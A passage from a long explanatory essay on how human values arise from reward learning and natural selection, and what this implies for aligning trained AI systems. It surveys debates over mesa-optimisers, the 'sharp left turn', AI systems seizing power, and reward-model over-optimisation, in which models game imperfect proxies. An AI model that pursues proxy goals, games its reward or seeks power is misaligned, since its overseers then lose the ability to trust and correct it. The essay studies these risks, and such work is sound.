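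Rigoli thinks curiosity might still count as an acquired reward, because a child values a new toy only while it is new. But a child who tires of one toy is just as eager for the next, so the interest in novelty itself doesn't fade.

Human ethical values are harder to explain. Rigoli cites a large body of research suggesting that people acquire them in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them as adults, whereas a laboratory animal can lose interest in a cue within days. If values simply followed rewards, the man who can't smell his grandmother's soup would gradually stop wanting to cook it.

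He may be getting other rewards, such as his family's company on Sundays. Extinction may also be less complete than it looks. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one place often responds to it again in another, so some of the old learning must survive. Nobody has established whether conditioned reinforcers recover in the same way. People also choose surroundings that suit their values, and a devout person who spends time with other believers rarely goes long without encouragement. The spoiled-reward test could separate these explanations in principle, but nobody can remove decades of approval from an adult's life to see which values remain.

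### Recognising a brother or sister

Some attachments don't start with a reward. Helping a sibling can increase inclusive fitness, and having children with one usually reduces it, because the children are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. But people can't see relatedness. To find out what cues they use instead, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, asked roughly 600 people about their childhoods and siblings.

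Two cues predicted how people felt about their siblings. The first was seeing their own mother care for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. Older siblings who had seen this were generous towards the younger one and averse to the thought of sex with them, however long the two had lived together. Younger siblings can't have seen an older one as a newborn, and their feelings depended on the second cue, how many years they had shared a home. The measures of generosity included favours done and willingness to donate a kidney.

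Natural experiments show what happens when the cue is wrong. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children of similar age used to grow up together in communal houses. Joseph Shepher (1971) examined 2,769 marriages among people from kibbutzim and found none between two people who had stayed in the same group throughout their first six years. However, women usually married men a few years older, so marriages within an age group would have been uncommon anyway. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009) interviewed 60 people who had grown up in such groups. Many remembered being attracted to their peers, and few described any aversion. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel (2012) found that peers who had lived together longer were more generous toward each other and more averse to sex with each other.

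The evidence from Taiwan is stronger because families there wanted the couples to marry. Some parents adopted a young girl and raised her as a future wife for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf (1970) compared 132 of these marriages with 171 in which the bride joined the household as an adult. About 46% of the first group ended in divorce or involved adultery by the wife, compared with about 10% of the second. Couples who had grown up together also had about 30% fewer children.

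Critics pointed out that adopted daughters often had low status and were treated harshly, which could have harmed their marriages. Wolf answered with records of more than 14,000 women, in which the effect was strongest for those adopted before age three. Low status alone wouldn't easily explain that pattern, although girls adopted as babies may have differed in other ways from those adopted later.

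The couples felt the aversion even though they knew they weren't related. They probably didn't learn it from reward or punishment, since their parents encouraged the match. Growing up with someone appears to produce the aversion directly, through an inherited rule. This rule works well when the children in a household are mostly siblings, but it can do great harm when they aren't. So frequent experience shaped the couples' feelings as evidence of who was kin, rather than as reward.

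### Sweetness and what follows it

Sweetness is a rough guide to a food's energy, and animals get more information about that energy after they swallow. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues (2008) studied mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. The mice still learned to prefer the place where they had drunk sugar solution. They formed no such preference for sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Drinking sugar also increased dopamine in their brains.

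Mice that can taste sweetness learn from both the taste and the signal that sugar triggers from the gut to the brain. Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues (2020), in *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, offered mice sugar and an artificial sweetener that they initially liked about equally. Within two days, the mice were drinking almost nothing but sugar. They didn't develop this preference when the researchers silenced the nerve cells that carry the gut signal.

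The learning formula shows why people may keep enjoying diet drinks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the taste of a sugary drink is worth 0.4 and its energy 0.6, so that its flavour comes to be worth 1. If the manufacturer replaces the sugar with a sweetener, the flavour's value falls towards 0.4, reaching about 0.46 after ten drinks at the earlier learning rate. It doesn't fall to zero because sweetness is a primary reward, so people like it even without the energy. Experience with the new drink can correct only the part of the liking that came from energy.

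The correction also requires an animal to have the relevant experience. Rigoli describes rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When they were full, they pressed it just as often as hungry rats, as long as no food came. Once they ate the food while full, they soon stopped pressing. Until then, they had not experienced food being worth less when they weren't hungry.

Removing the energy from sweet drinks does affect people's bodies. Janne de Ruyter and colleagues (2012) gave 641 Dutch children a daily drink for 18 months, sweetened with either sugar or a calorie-free substitute. The sugar group gained 7.37 kg on average and the other group 6.35 kg, so the children didn't make up all of the missing energy by eating more. Susan Swithers and Terry Davidson (2008) had found the opposite in rats, which gained more weight on yogurt with saccharin than on yogurt with sugar. They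 argued that the rats had learned to stop treating sweetness as a sign of energy, but other researchers haven't always reproduced the result. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners to control weight, partly because long-term users tend to be heavier, though this may be because heavier people are more likely to choose sweeteners.

The gut signal brings a person's tastes closer to the energy in food, but energy was only a stand-in for survival and reproduction. For someone who already eats too much, the signal is counterproductive because it makes the sugary drink more attractive than the diet one. A signal that reflected the risk of diabetes at fifty would help, but the gut can't provide one.

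### Would different rewards have produced different values?

Pope and Turner think human values aren't very sensitive to the exact settings of a person's reward circuitry. Turner points to people born blind, who presumably miss many rewards that the brain would otherwise produce in response to sights such as a smiling face. As far as he can tell, they care about other people as much as anyone else does. He also imagines a version of someone whose rewards for spiders and small furry animals were swapped, and expects that person and the original would mostly get along. Pope adds that someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't want a future without dogs, even after becoming immensely powerful.

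Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) proposes a mechanism that would explain some of this. He divides the brain into a large learning system, which begins life without useful knowledge, and a much smaller steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes specify. The steering system supplies innate signals such as pain, sweetness and the comfort of touch. The learning system builds a picture of the world and learns to predict those signals. Eventually, just thinking of a cake or a friend brings on part of the original reaction. A blind baby can therefore learn to love its mother from her voice, warmth and smell.

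Blindness is a fairly easy test, however, because it removes one source of information and leaves many of the rewards intact. People born unable to feel pain provide a harder one. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested twelve of them and found that they recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else, but tended to underestimate the pain of injuries when they couldn't see a facial expression or hear a cry. This partly supports Turner, since the patients could understand a kind of suffering they had never felt. But their knowledge doesn't fully replace the missing signal, because people with this condition often burn themselves or walk on broken bones even though they have been told of the danger.

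Pope accepts that reward circuitry affects values. When a commenter asked whether a snake with human intelligence would acquire human values if it grew up among people, Pope replied that it would probably learn to value very different things, because it wouldn't have human-like reward circuitry. His claim is best read as applying to the differences normally found between people.

Addiction is the strongest evidence that a change in reward can overturn a person's priorities. According to *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, a leading hypothesis starts from the fact that addictive drugs increase dopamine signalling chemically, even when the user fully expects the effect. The prediction error therefore never disappears. David Redish (2004) expressed this idea in a model, which in simplified form replaces the usual error with

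error = the larger of (R − V + D) and D

where D is the part of the dopamine signal that the drug produces directly. With R = 1, α = 0.2 and D = 0.1, the value of a drug cue passes 1 after about eleven doses and then rises by 0.02 with every further dose. It reaches about 2.8 after a hundred doses and 4.8 after two hundred. The value of an ordinary reward would have levelled off at 1.

Redish's model predicts that blocking shouldn't happen with drugs, because there is always some error left to learn from. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues (2007) tested this in rats with cocaine and found that blocking did occur. The model therefore can't be quite right, though drug cues do trigger craving and relapse even after long abstinence.

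Patients who take drugs that imitate dopamine for Parkinson's disease are a cleaner example, because they weren't looking for a new source of pleasure. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients and found problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating in 17.1% of those who took these drugs and 6.9% of those who didn't. The comparison wasn't randomised, but doctors also report that the behaviour often subsides when patients reduce the dose.

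Most people who try drugs still keep their priorities. In an American survey from the early 1990s, about 23% of people who had ever used heroin had become dependent on it, as had 17% of those who had used cocaine. Many American soldiers became addicted to heroin in Vietnam, but Lee Robins found that only a small minority of them became addicted again within three years of coming home. This fits the finding that an animal's learned responses depend on where it learned them, although heroin was also harder to get in the United States, which may also have contributed.

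People's values therefore seem to withstand the loss of one signal among several that point the same way, but they are less secure against a strong new signal that points elsewhere. People will refuse a device that stimulates their reward circuits at the cost of a relative's life. Pope counts this as a kind of misalignment, but it is roughly what the circuits' history would lead one to expect. Natural selection adjusted those circuits according to how people actually behaved, so people never had to maximise the reward itself, and addicts go wrong by pursuing it too faithfully.

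### Caring about the far future

In the comments on Pope's essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai offers the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a counterexample to Belrose's claim that values come from frequent feedback. Bostrom worries about "astronomical waste", the loss of an immense number of good future lives if humanity settles space too late or never. Nobody alive today will find out whether that loss happens, so Bostrom can't have learned to care about it from the outcome.

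In a comment on Pope's essay, Belrose replies that people acquire such goals in ways that weren't available to biological evolution. She says it took thousands of years of cultural change before anyone even had the idea of a long future that a short life might affect.

Plenty of people understand Bostrom's argument and don't much care, so something else has to turn the idea into a value, and one candidate is approval. A student praised for taking the far future seriously could come to value it through ordinary conditioned reinforcement, and the feedback would be frequent even though the outcome is remote. Approval may work this way on a large scale in religion, where billions of people have cared about an afterlife they can't observe, usually with regular encouragement from family and fellow believers.

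People may also copy a goal without getting any reward for it. Rigoli calls this *imitative incentive learning*, and his best evidence comes from children aged three to five. Giving them a plastic disc for correct answers improved their performance only after they had watched other children receive discs. Rigoli concludes that the children wanted the discs for their own sake, because they had never received anything else with the discs. But the children might instead have assumed that the discs were good for something. Rigoli also acknowledges that few studies have isolated the effect.

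A third possibility is that people extend values they already have. Rigoli imagines someone who has learned to enjoy religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to parents, and who comes to value tradition in general. Similarly, someone who loves children and sees no reason why a birth date should matter might come to care about children born in a thousand years. Rigoli calls this kind of generalisation speculative. Dai similarly suggests that Bostrom's concern could come from valuing philosophy and following its conclusions, but he isn't sure what valuing philosophy consists of.

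Belrose's reply is enough to defend a modest version of her claim, in which everyday rewards supply the first values and culture builds on them. The stronger version, in which people value only things that give them frequent feedback, still seems wrong, because imitation and reasoning can apparently add goals without such feedback. The modest version is hard to refute, since almost any adult value has earned somebody's praise at some point. Better evidence would come from people who kept such a value for years after their friends began to disapprove of them for it.

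However it arises, concern for the far future isn't corrected by its results the way a taste for sugar is corrected by sugar's effects in the gut. Someone who gives money to help people in the year 3000 will soon hear what their friends think of the gift, but will never find out whether it helped.

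## Is evolution or a human lifetime the better comparison for training an AI?

Natural selection and individual learning both shaped people's values, and writers on AI disagree about which one AI training resembles. Writers who compare training to selection tend to expect AI systems to acquire goals their developers never intended. Those who compare it to a lifetime of learning are usually more hopeful.

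The pessimistic argument is that natural selection optimised humans for inclusive fitness, yet humans don't pursue it, even now that they know what it is. So training a system on a criterion, however thoroughly, need not produce a system that pursues it.

This conclusion is modest, because one example is enough to show that something can happen. A single example gives much less support to the stronger claims people often want the argument to establish, for instance that the gap between criterion and motive will be large, or that AI developers won't be able to close it.

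### From an example to a forecast

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues gave the argument its technical form in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a process that searches for good systems a *base optimiser*. If the system it finds also searches for ways to reach a goal, they call that system a *mesa-optimiser*. Natural selection is a base optimiser, and a person planning a journey is a mesa-optimiser, but a plant that only follows inherited routines is not a mesa-optimiser.

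Hubinger and his colleagues used evolution to illustrate how a mesa-optimiser's goal can differ from the base optimiser's criterion, but they gave a reason the example could mislead. Early humans had no way to learn about DNA, whereas a language model has read a lot about what people want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated human evolution as evidence in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In the passage that Pope quotes, Yudkowsky writes that training hard on an exact, simple criterion doesn't create a matching goal inside the system, and that this is what happened in "the only case we know about". In his view, people still served reproductive fitness when they took up farming and stopped much later, when contraception and many other technologies arrived too quickly for selection to respond.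 On this view, a long record of good behaviour while abilities grow slowly would not show that the behaviour will last.

Soares turned this into a forecast he called the *sharp left turn*. He expects an AI system's abilities to start improving across many fields at once, while the training that made it behave well fails to carry over. His example is that people who could reason about fitness invented condoms instead of pursuing it.

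Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of their examples is the sweetener sucralose, which satisfies an evolved taste for energy-rich food without providing any energy. They expect a similar result from training an AI to be helpful. The AI might come to want something like cheerful replies from users, and a more capable version could find things that satisfy this want better than any real user does.

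The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that AI developers will try to make AIs behave well in unfamiliar conditions, whereas no one was trying to make evolved creatures keep pursuing fitness in such conditions. He also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares blur the difference between an AI whose goals are slightly wrong and one that would try to take power from everyone. Clara Collier complained in the magazine *Asterisk* that they barely defend the idea of a sudden leap in ability, though much of their case depends on it. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, of the AI company Mechanize, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on analogies where it needs evidence from existing AI systems. These critics could all accept that the criterion that shapes a system need not become its motive. They mostly dispute how large the gap between the two will be and whether developers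 can close it.

### Pope's comparison with a lifetime

Pope thinks evolution is the wrong stage to focus on. If we know how a person learns, what their brain finds rewarding and what surroundings they grew up in, the history of selection doesn't help us predict their values. He would therefore study how people learn values from rewards, which he argues is much like how AI training works.

His main reason is that experience changes a brain similarly to how training changes a neural network, while selection can change only genes. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce its errors, and experience adjusts the connections in a brain. A human genome has about 3 billion letters and a brain has very roughly 86 trillion connections, so genes can't set the connections one by one.

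| | Natural selection | One person's learning | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Numbers in the network |
| Source of feedback | Survival and reproduction | Inborn rewards and surprises | A measure that developers choose |
| Range of ability | Worms to humans | Infants to adults | Random output to expert work in some fields |

However, gradient descent still depends on what the network does in training. In a simple case, each step changes the network's numbers θ by

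−α × average of [ ℓ′(f(x)) × ∂f(x)/∂θ ]

Here x is a training example, f(x) is the network's output, and α is the step size. ℓ measures the error in the output, and ℓ′ is how quickly that error changes as the output changes. The last factor depends on the network's inner workings, so gradient descent does use information that was not available to selection. But with a smooth measure such as squared error, ℓ′ is zero whenever the output is exactly right. If the network gets every training example exactly right, gradient descent stops changing its numbers, whatever goal produced those outputs.

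If a model that pursues working software and one that pursues passed tests write the same flawless programs in training, gradient descent will not push either toward the other's goal. Access to the network's internals makes each correction more precise, but the corrections are based on its outputs. Gradient descent may still be more likely to produce one goal than the other, and only research on neural networks can show which.

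Pope also points out that there are billions of people, each with slightly different rewards and surroundings, but humans evolved only once. The number of people helps less than it seems to, because nearly all of them share the same basic reward circuitry. We can learn more about what pain contributes to human values from Danziger's twelve patients who couldn't feel it than from a million people who can. A commenter called Flow made a similar objection in the discussion of the intelligent snake. Pope had agreed that a snake raised among people would learn very different values, and Flow found it odd that he still gave evolution so little weight, since his human examples all start with human brains.

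Sourbut suggests looking at animals in general, not only humans, since selection has shaped drives in an enormous number of species. He concedes that humans may be the only animals that can reflect on their drives, which is the ability that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares.

Another commenter, wolajacy, argues that evolution covers a much wider range of ability, because selection produced both ants and people, while the cleverest person is not very different from the average one. Someone worried about an AI far more capable than its developers might therefore learn more from evolution. Pope's example of a dog lover who becomes immensely powerful doesn't fully answer this argument, because the dog lover gains influence but still has a human mind. Nobody has seen what happens to human values in a far more capable mind.

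Pope's remaining advantage is that researchers can watch people learn today, while the conditions in which humans evolved are mostly lost. But researchers can't rear children with different rewards to see what happens. Pope originally gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his predictions, evolution about 4%, and other evidence the rest. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning, which avoid many of these difficulties.

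Evolution and a human lifetime also correspond to different stages of building an AI. Natural selection shaped people's reward circuitry, and the closest equivalent in AI is the developer's choice of a reward. A person's learning then corresponds to training. A taste for sugar that leads people to buy soft drinks is therefore evidence of the danger of choosing a poor reward. It is weaker evidence that training on a good reward would fail to instil the intended values.

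### Did selection ever aim at fitness?

Kaj Sotala disputes the premise that selection optimised humans for fitness. He argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the goal of selection.

His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Of her 100 moths, 36 have two genes for pale wings, 48 have one pale gene and one dark, and 16 have two dark. She breeds all of the first group, three-quarters of the mixed group and half of the last. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 genes, the pale gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark gene goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. But the breeder was choosing pale wings, and the fitness figures only measure the effect of her choice.

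In nature, the traits that selection favours keep changing. Dark moths did better in England's sooty industrial cities, and pale moths did better again once the air was cleaner. Selection can even lower average fitness. If some bushes grow trunks and shade out their neighbours, trees will take over. But the trees then shade one another and spend energy on trunks, so they may produce less fruit than the bushes did.

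Sotala argues that natural selection gave people a mixture of concerns, including a concern for children, and that people still have that mixture. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ache of Paraguay, parents killed or abandoned about a fifth of their children, and researchers counted 54 infanticides among 141 births in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Couples who now weigh a second child against other things they want are doing what people have always done. Sotala adds that developers can train an AI steadily towards one thing, so its goals might hold up better in new conditions than people's have.

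The AI researcher Leo Gao accepts most of the biology but thinks the warning still holds. Selection favoured dark wings in one century and pale wings in another because each colour helped animals survive and reproduce at the time, so survival and reproduction describe what selection favours better than either colour does. More importantly, the warning doesn't require a fixed target. Drives that once reliably led to surviving children now do so less reliably, and a similar change in an AI would be worrying whatever its original target is called. Another critic adds that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the danger and physical strain of pregnancy.

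Another reply is that Sotala's distinction is itself part of the problem. In a cold place, selection favours thick fur, but it equally favours a rule that grows thick fur in the cold and thin fur in the heat, because both have the same effect there. Selection can't favour fitness separately from the traits that produce it. Similarly, a developer who rewards good behaviour in training also rewards every goal that would produce that behaviour there, and the model may acquire whichever goal is simplest to learn.

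Sotala later accepted a weak version of the warning, that a trained system's behaviour may drift by some unknown amount in new conditions. He rejected the strong version, that human history shows it will drift so far that nobody would recognise the original goal. Gao replies that the weak version is enough, because abstract motives can lead to behaviour that nobody has seen before. For example, people feared death and disease throughout history but wiped out smallpox only in the twentieth century. Sotala answers that ancient people would have understood that achievement and probably cheered.

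They are both right about smallpox, but the lesson for an AI developer depends on what the AI has learned to want. New abilities would let an AI with a good goal achieve it in ways the developer would welcome, but a slightly wrong goal might look harmless until the AI had new ways to pursue it.

### What the jump in human ability shows

Pope answered Soares's forecast in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that most animals lose what they have learned when they die, so only their genes carry improvements to the next generation. Human culture changed this by letting people pass on what they learn. If a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the generation that selection needs for one step. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their children, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times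 faster than genes do.

Unlike evolution, AI developers don't let a model learn through billions of steps, then delete it and keep only a tiny adjustment to the design of the next one. Researchers have tried AI methods with one learning process inside another, and in one of them the inner process used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation. Pope concludes that AI training has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover.

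Pope compares evolution to a carmaker run by insane clowns, who fit landmines to their cars in place of hubcaps. A sensible carmaker learns nothing about its own cars when the clowns' cars explode. He says that to repeat the human case, developers would have to deliberately build an inner learner whose goals did not refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

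Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that these conditions are far too strict. He says an inner learner could arise without anyone intending it and wouldn't need a billionfold advantage to escape control. Pope replied that he was listing what it would take to repeat the human mechanism, and that AI could still go wrong in other ways.

Mowshowitz also thinks everyone would be less worried about AI if civilisation had advanced slowly over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He concludes that what actually happened must be a reason to be more worried.

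Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a general feature of optimisation makes abilities outrun good behaviour. If the human jump was certain given that feature and had a 10% chance without it, their estimate should rise to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%. But Pope thinks the bottleneck made the jump almost inevitable either way. If the jump had a 99% chance without the feature, the estimate should rise only to about 20.2%. Evolution would then provide some evidence, as Mowshowitz argues, but too little to matter much, as Pope argues.

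Pope's conclusion requires a certainty about the bottleneck that is hard to justify. Monkeys learn to fear snakes from one another, and young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, so other species also pass on some of what they learn. Something else must have allowed human knowledge to build up, and nobody is certain what it was.

AI training has also changed since Pope wrote. Developers now train models to work through hard problems in very long chains of reasoning. Each chain slightly resembles a lifetime, because a lot happens before a single result is judged. But the model keeps what it has learned when it starts the next chain, and developers can train on the reasoning itself as well as the result, neither of which was possible with natural selection.

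Pope applies his argument to values as well. He treats a forager and a modern office worker as separate training runs, because their similar brains learned from different experiences. The difference between them is then not an example of a system that learned one thing in training and misbehaved in new conditions. The correction is fair, since someone who grows up beside a supermarket learns to like what it sells. But it offers limited reassurance about AI, because developers usually train a model, fix its weights, and then release it into conditions that its training didn't cover.

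Mowshowitz draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same correction. He sees little reason to expect a system's values to stay good if they depend so heavily on the details of training and developers keep changing those details as they build more capable systems. Pope replied that a system's values could hardly come from anything other than the details of its training. This dependence lets developers control a system's values, but only if they know which details matter.

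Selection never entirely stopped acting on culture, either. Mowshowitz mentions celibate monastic orders, which stayed small because their members left no children. He thinks selection was better at keeping culture favorable to reproduction when culture changed slowly. AI developers can respond much faster than selection, but the systems they supervise can also change much faster than a religion.

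### Easy targets and countless attempts

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller draws a different warning from the same history. He compares genes to human developers and brains to a superintelligent AI, because in both cases something slow and limited depends on something much faster and more capable. He asks readers to imagine an animal about 540 million years ago with new senses and a brain that learns from rewards. Nothing in the environment identifies which situations should feel rewarding, so the animal could learn to approach predators, a danger that Ackley and Littman's simulated agents also faced.

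Miller argues that selection solved this problem through immense failure. Quadrillions of animals lived and died, and only the reward circuits that worked well enough survive. He also notes that most species have gone extinct. Anyone who judges selection by living animals therefore sees only its successes.

This doesn't show how many attempts a designer would need. Species also die out because the climate changes or a competitor arrives, so extinction doesn't necessarily mean their drives were faulty. A designer can also rule out some bad rewards in advance, such as one for approaching predators. Singh and colleagues needed only a few thousand candidates to find a useful penalty for thirst, although their simulated world was very simple and failures had no consequences for them.

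The comments under Pope's essay contain the most direct argument about whether selection's success is encouraging. Joachim Bartosik asked what human learning is supposed to aim at. If human values are just whatever humans learn, then humans learn them by definition, and the comparison shows nothing about AI. Belrose suggested that the aim is roughly to learn what contributed to fitness in ancestral conditions, such as cooperation, sex, a fear of death and a taste for rich food. She thinks people are quite well aligned by that standard.

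Dai replied that this sounded like lowering the goal until it was easy enough to reach. He asked why selection produced stand-ins for fitness that must sometimes have reduced it even in ancestral times, and suggested that anything closer to fitness was too hard to instil. The stand-ins were easy enough to instil and worked well enough, at least until pornography, birth control and processed food appeared. Selection also had millions or billions of attempts, and one failed attempt was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

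Belrose agreed that fitness is very hard to instil, because it is sparse and extends beyond a lifetime. But she drew the opposite conclusion, that "evolution suggests alignment should be easy". She expected creatures built by selection to have values that are easy to learn, since it would be surprising if selection had used a harder method than it needed.

The two agree about most of the history but disagree about whether a developer's goal for an AI resembles the goals selection found. If selection settled on the goals that were easiest to instill, its success shows only that some goals are easy to instill, and a developer might still fail with a goal chosen for other reasons. Belrose's argument therefore supports optimism about goals that, like food, friendship or approval, give frequent and reliable feedback, but not about goals in general.

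Some of what developers want is probably hard to reward directly. They can give a model feedback on whether each answer is polite and relevant. It is harder to reward a model for advice that proves sound ten years later, or for not seizing power when it could do so safely, because training may never include the real situation. Developers have to use stand-ins for such goals, as natural selection did.

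Belrose answers that developers can train AI systems to imitate the human thinking that leads to long-term goals. People already care about distant outcomes, and their writing shows how they reason about them, so a model could get feedback on every word without waiting for the outcome. This is an advantage over natural selection, which had no examples to copy. A model trained this way might still reproduce the reasoning without coming to care about the outcomes.

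Dai also asks how an AI could learn to value doing what is right, or following good philosophy, when even professional philosophers disagree about what these involve. Pope's essay contrasts fitness, which ancestral people had no concept of, with things people can easily form ideas about. An AI can form ideas about morality, but what people have written contains many competing ones. By imitating people, it would pick up their habit of arguing about these ideas, and it isn't obvious which conclusions it would reach.

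### Could designers do better than selection?

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose calls the evolutionary analogy "now-debunked". This goes too far if it is also meant to reject the modest claim that the criterion that shapes a mind need not become one of its motives. Pope himself thinks that people are misaligned with their own reward circuitry, so a human lifetime is a second example of this.

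How far human values are from what evolution selected for depends on the standard used. People are far from wanting inclusive fitness for its own sake, but fairly close to wanting the things that used to produce it. Selection looks more successful still by Cannell's measure, the number of living humans. None of these measures shows how far an AI would be from its developer's goal. A model that had learned something close to that goal might satisfy a developer who wanted friendly conversation, but not one who gave it control of a power grid.

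Whether designers can do better than natural selection depends partly on what happens when they fail. Suppose selection had a 1% chance of finding a workable set of drives on each attempt. With 500 independent attempts, it would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. A developer might have a 90% chance of success on each attempt, but if any failure were irreversible, the chance of getting through ten attempts without one would be only about 35%.

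These numbers are invented. Developers can also make many of their mistakes on systems too weak to do lasting harm, and Pope expects what they learn to carry over to stronger ones. He compared eight methods of making AI behave well with eleven advances in AI design and expected no serious conflict between any method and any advance, even though the people behind the advances hadn't tried to keep the older methods working. Mowshowitz replies that those systems all had roughly similar abilities, and he expects the methods to fail on much more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that developers can't safely practise on a system strong enough to overpower them. If abilities grow gradually, developers will have more chances to find out who is right while they can still correct a failure.

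## What happens when an AI is trained on a proxy for the outcome?

People who ask a chatbot for financial advice may not learn for years whether it was sound. Developers can't wait that long, so they train the model on something they can measure immediately, such as whether a rater likes the answer. The first link, between the outcome and the reward, is therefore very important. Training tends to make that link less reliable, because a model that gets better at earning the reward also gets better at finding answers the reward overrates.

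### Three rewards for a language model

A *reward model* is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers collect comparisons from raters and train the network to give the preferred answers higher scores. They usually assume that a rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

where R is an answer's score. An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88% of the time. A reward model can score any answer on any subject, but it may misjudge answers unlike those the raters compared. The raters make mistakes too, for example by preferring an answer that agrees with them.

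A *process reward* scores each step of a model's reasoning. People can label the steps by hand, or developers can estimate how useful each step is. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method in which a second model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed from step three but only 2 of 16 from step four, step four probably contains a mistake.

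An *outcome reward* depends only on the result, like the pass-or-fail rewards that DeepSeek used for mathematics and programming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares outcome rewards with process rewards, which score the intermediate steps. Outcome rewards are easy to use at scale but don't show which step mattered. Process rewards give more frequent feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to hack if they are badly specified.

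| Reward | How dense | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model of preferences | One graded score per answer | Unfamiliar answers and raters' mistakes |
| Score for each reasoning step | One score per step | Steps that sound right but aren't |
| Automatic check of the result | One pass or fail per attempt | Bad work that passes and good work that fails |

### When a higher score means a worse answer

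If developers train a model hard enough against an imperfect reward, its true performance can start to fall while its reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

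They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To compare different amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the new answers had moved from the starting model's, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average of log(p_new / p_start) over the new answers, where p_start and p_new are an answer's probabilities before and after optimisation. If a model came to always give an answer it had previously given once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence would be log 1,000, about 6.9.

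With d as the square root of the divergence, and the starting model's score set to 0, two simple curves fitted the true scores:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = 10 it is 10 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the whole gain is lost, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting model's.

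Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which shows how many answers the proxy would have to choose from to get that far:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |

With these invented coefficients, nobody would reach the peak by sampling. In the experiments, some true scores peaked and fell within 60,000 answers, so β must have been larger relative to α.

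The same coefficients have a different effect in reinforcement learning, where they would put the peak at a d of about 8,100. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 instead, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, and the gain is gone at d = 7.39. Reinforcement learning also moves a model much further from its starting point than sampling does. Each training step builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

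Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to better true scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

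Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose that true quality and the proxy's error both follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. Answers that the proxy scores 2 points above the mean are then truly 1 point above it on average, and those scored 4 points above are truly 2 points above. The proxy would overstate how good these answers are, but answers with higher proxy scores would still be better on average. Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

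They also warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models, because their own models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They did not measure the gap between what raters prefer and what people want, because they defined the gold model's scores as the truth.

### What later studies changed

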